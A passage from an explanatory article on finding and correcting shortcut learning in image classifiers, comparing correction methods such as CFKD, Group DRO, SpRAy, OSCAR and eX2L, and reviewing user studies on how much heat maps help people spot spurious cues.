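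The label in Squares is the brightness of the small square. Smiling and Blond are sets of celebrity faces. The cue is the opacity of a watermark in Smiling and the person's gender in Blond. Camelyon17 contains tissue samples with and without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. Follicles contains ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, and their size is a naturally occurring cue. In the symmetric versions, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images of both classes. In the asymmetric versions, the cue was evenly split in one class and matched the label in 98% of the images of the other.

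The second column gives the average group accuracy, in per cent, on test images before any correction. The other columns give the change from each method, in percentage points, with correct group labels.

| Dataset | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
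| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
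| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

No method was reliable on every dataset. CFKD came first on six of the nine, but on the asymmetric Camelyon17 it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

Some of CFKD's lead comes from the setup. Its teacher was a second network, trained on balanced data that the other methods never had. This network stood in for a human expert, who would have to judge thousands of generated images. Bender also helped invent CFKD. DFR was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on held-out photos, but here it reused training photos, usually 32, which the network already labelled perfectly.

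All the datasets except the Follicles sets had only 800 training images, including eight from each minority group, and two validation images per minority group. Delzer and Bender chose these sizes to imitate medical data. Two images per group are too few for choosing settings, which probably explains some of the uneven results.

Heat maps play a limited part in this comparison. CFKD uses generated images instead. The other four methods require knowing which images contain the cue, and a heat map is one way to find out.

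### Where SpRAy failed

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy in place of the correct ones. It produced good labels for both versions of Squares. For four of the nine datasets it produced none that they could use. These were the two versions of Blond, the asymmetric Smiling and the symmetric Camelyon17. (Their text lists the symmetric Smiling as the failure, but their tables have results for that version and none for the other.)

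On the symmetric Smiling dataset, SpRAy put 30 photos in the group of people who weren't smiling but had a strong watermark, and only 20% of them belonged there. RR-ClArC reached 57.0% on this dataset with SpRAy's labels, compared with 68.7% with the correct ones. On Follicles, it scored 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, less than the uncorrected network's 72.5%. On the symmetric Squares, it scored higher with SpRAy's labels than with the correct ones, 86.8% against 79.6%, so differences of this size can also be noise.

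The paper gives several reasons for the failures. Gender shows in many parts of a face, so heat maps of decisions based on it don't resemble one another. The watermark was in every photo and differed only in opacity, while the horse photos either had a tag or didn't. A group of ten images may also be too small to form a visible cluster.

Other patterns can hide the one a researcher is looking for. On Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images with a black bar across them, and on Blond it grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they were looking for differences in hospital and gender. But the black bar occurred only in images of healthy tissue, so it may have been a second, unplanned shortcut. SpRAy may be better at suggesting hypotheses than at labelling images.

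The manual work required also limits the method. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots. The best layer for the maps varied, and so did the other settings. They knew the answer while they searched, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could have found the same groups.

### Locating a shortcut across a dataset

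*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which needs no clusters. It requires the user to name a suspected attribute, such as gender, and uses three networks: the network under test, a reference network trained on the same task with balanced data, and a network trained to predict the suspected attribute.

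For each test photo, the method makes a Grad-CAM map from each network, divides it into a grid and ranks the cells by average score. It then takes each cell's median rank over all photos. If the tested network uses the same places as the attribute network, more than the reference explains, their rankings should still be similar after accounting for the reference ranking. Achara and colleagues measure this with a partial correlation. They use linear regression to remove the part of both rankings that the reference ranking predicts, then correlate what is left.

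Suppose a face has four regions, and the three networks rank them as follows, with 1 for the most important.

| Region | Reference | Tested network | Gender network | Left over, tested | Left over, gender | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Eyes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.28 |
| Mouth and chin | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1.7 | −1.6 | 2.72 |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 |

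The partial correlation is 0.80. Most of it comes from the mouth and chin, which the tested network and the gender network both rank higher than the reference predicts. The background also adds to it, although both networks rank it last. A region can therefore have a high contribution even when both networks rank it low, so the contributions need checking against the ranks.

Achara and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair on 9,950 photos of blond women and non-blond men, plus just 25 of blond men and 25 of non-blond women. The partial correlation was 0.96, and the contributions were highest on the lower face. The correlation fell and became negative as they added photos of the two rare groups.

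They also tested whether a simple classifier could predict gender from each network's last features. It did so almost perfectly for the biased network (0.982, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) and nearly as well for the balanced one (0.972). A network can contain information about gender without using it for the task, so this common check can't show on its own that a network relies on a shortcut.

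The contributions can also help repair the network without retraining. Achara and colleagues weakened the feature maps in regions associated with the attribute and strengthened them in regions associated with the task. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The control used the same weights in shuffled positions.

| Network and data | Before | OSCAR weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
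| ResNet-50, hair colour | 20.79 | 74.80 | 21.14 |
| InceptionV3, hair colour | 17.19 | 37.99 | 27.07 |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 25.87 | 30.25 | 21.20 |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.62 | 33.36 | 26.10 |

The method works very well in the first row and hardly at all on the X-rays, where the task was to find fluid around the lungs and the suspected attribute was the patient's sex. Achara and colleagues think the signs of a patient's sex are spread over the whole X-ray and the fluid isn't always in the same place. OSCAR also assumes that the images line up, as cropped faces do. In ordinary photos, where a racket can be anywhere, a median rank for the top left cell would mean little.

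A single set of ranks for a whole dataset can hide shortcuts that occur in only some photos. In a follow-up, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues compute the contributions for each image and then cluster them, much as SpRAy clusters heat maps. On five datasets they found several coexisting patterns with different error rates, so an auditor can start with the groups that contain the most errors.

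### Training against a heat map

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) uses heat maps during training. It trains two networks together, one to predict the label and one to predict the cue, such as the background of a dog photo. The loss is the sum of both classification losses and a penalty for similarity between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps. The penalty grows when both maps are bright in the same place, which pushes the label network towards other evidence.

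Spawrious is a set of generated photos of dog breeds on backgrounds that change between training and test. On the hard version, eX2L reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.31%, averaged over three runs with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Ordinary training reached 54.91%, Group DRO 54.40%, and DANN, a method that hides the background from the classifier's features, 55.41%. On the easy version, Group DRO scored higher than eX2L, with 90.32% against 88.05%.

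Sampling complicates the comparison because eX2L depends heavily on drawing photos evenly from all groups. On coloured digits, its worst-group accuracy in validation was 66.43% with even sampling and 5.38% without. Group DRO also used even sampling, so it is the fairest method to compare it with. eX2L's lead of about 12 points on the hard version is some evidence that the penalty helps, but not strong evidence, because there were only three runs and their results varied widely.

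The result also depended on how similarity was measured. The 66.31% comes from the mean absolute difference between the maps. The Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence, gave 38.02%, with a standard deviation of 36.1 points. Medina and colleagues also screened the KL divergence, but it wasn't among the best measures. One likely problem is that Grad-CAM's ReLU leaves many cells at zero, which can make the divergence infinite.

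A penalty on heat maps can only work if the misleading cue and the real evidence are in different places. This is true of a dog and its background, but not of the coloured digits, where shape and colour share the same pixels. A network can also satisfy the penalty by changing its map more than it changes the evidence it uses, since Grad-CAM maps don't always show what the network relies on. After this training, a map that avoids the cue is no longer independent evidence that the network ignores it, and accuracy on each group is a better test.

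eX2L needs a cue label for every training photo, so someone must already have found the shortcut. Simply deleting the cue from a finished network is often not enough. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, point out, for networks that classify by way of named concepts, that other concepts may still carry traces of the deleted one. A network that depended heavily on the cue may also have learned too little else to work without it.

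### How much maps help people

In all these methods, a person interprets a picture. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this step in two studies with crowd workers, using VGG-16 and AlexNet networks fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC 2007.

In one study, 43 workers saw heat maps for photos with exactly two kinds of object and had to name the object each map was for. They were right for 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps and 44.44% of the guided backpropagation maps. If they could choose only between the two objects, guessing would score 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM did only moderately better than chance and guided backpropagation did worse than chance. The study tested whether people can tell which class a map belongs to, not whether they can use it to find a classifier's errors.

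In the other study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet for photos that both networks had labelled correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16, the more accurate network, averaged 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Workers who preferred VGG-16's guided backpropagation maps may have been rating how clean the pictures looked, since these maps barely change when random weights replace the trained ones. Also, someone debugging a classifier usually has one network with an unknown fault, rather than a better and a worse one to compare.

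In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted bugs in classifiers, including misleading backgrounds, wrong training labels and layers with random weights, to test whether heat maps would reveal them. The maps could show a misleading background to someone who knew what to look for, but they didn't conclusively identify wrong labels. In a user study, participants failed to pick out defective networks from the maps and relied mainly on the predicted labels.

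This is consistent with the earlier result, because Selvaraju and colleagues showed workers only photos that both networks had classified correctly. The workers could therefore compare the networks only by their maps. When people can also see the predictions, a wrong label is easier to interpret than a highlighted region.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images with planted shortcuts and tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to a person who didn't know what it was. They found the methods ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The maps also produced false alarms, highlighting a planted feature in networks that didn't rely on it.

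Other controlled studies are about as discouraging. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, gave 150 crowd workers misclassified photos with their correct labels and asked them to guess the network's wrong label. Workers who also saw visual explanations guessed about 10% less accurately than those who didn't.

*The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a larger study, with 320 lay people and 11 experts, of whether heat maps help people decide if a classifier is right. Overall, the maps were no more effective than showing similar photos from the training set. When the task was to tell dog breeds apart, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone. The automatic scores that researchers use to rank maps also correlated poorly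 with how much the maps helped people.

Most participants in these studies were lay people who saw single photos briefly. A developer who sorts hundreds of maps, edits images and retrains the classifier can do better, as the doctor and nurse case suggests. The maps give the developer ideas about what to test, but the advantage comes largely from the testing.

### Cues that cover the whole image, and cues nobody suspects

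A heat map can easily reveal that a horse classifier uses a copyright tag as a shortcut, because the tag is small, in one place and unrelated to horses. A colour cast from a hospital's equipment spreads across the whole image, including the regions relevant to the diagnosis, so it can be nearly invisible even in a perfectly faithful heat map.

Suppose a 14×14 map divides a score of 10 among its 196 cells. A colour cast supplies 8 points, spread evenly, so each cell gets about 0.04. A tumour supplies the other 2 points, spread evenly over ten cells, which raises each of those to 0.24. After scaling, the tumour appears at full brightness and everything else at about a sixth of that. Four-fifths of the score came from the colour, but the picture suggests that the network recognised the tumour. Adding up the values, which few people do, shows that the ten bright cells hold only 24% of the total.

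Covering parts of the image doesn't reveal such a cue either, because the colour remains everywhere else. The edit has to change the whole image, for example by giving one hospital's samples the colours of the other's. The groups for the final measurement then come from the hospital records, so no heat map is needed to form them.

A misleading cue can also lie in the same place as the real evidence. In a tissue sample, the stain and the shape of the cells occupy the same pixels, so a map that marks the cells fits a sound classifier and a faulty one equally well. The map shows only a location, and the person reading it supplies the reason, usually the one they expected. Delzer and Bender note that SpRAy can sometimes separate such cues by clustering the relevance values of deeper layers, where colour and shape may belong to different feature maps. A person can't read those values directly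 as a picture.

If nobody suspects the cue, there is nothing to edit and no attribute to give to OSCAR or eX2L. A practical alternative is to group the images by whatever is on record, such as the camera, hospital, date, and patient's age and sex, and compare accuracy between groups. A gap may reveal a cue to investigate even when every heat map looks right. If no record mentions the cue, the remaining test is to run the network on photos from a new source and repeat the procedure from step 1 with any errors it makes.
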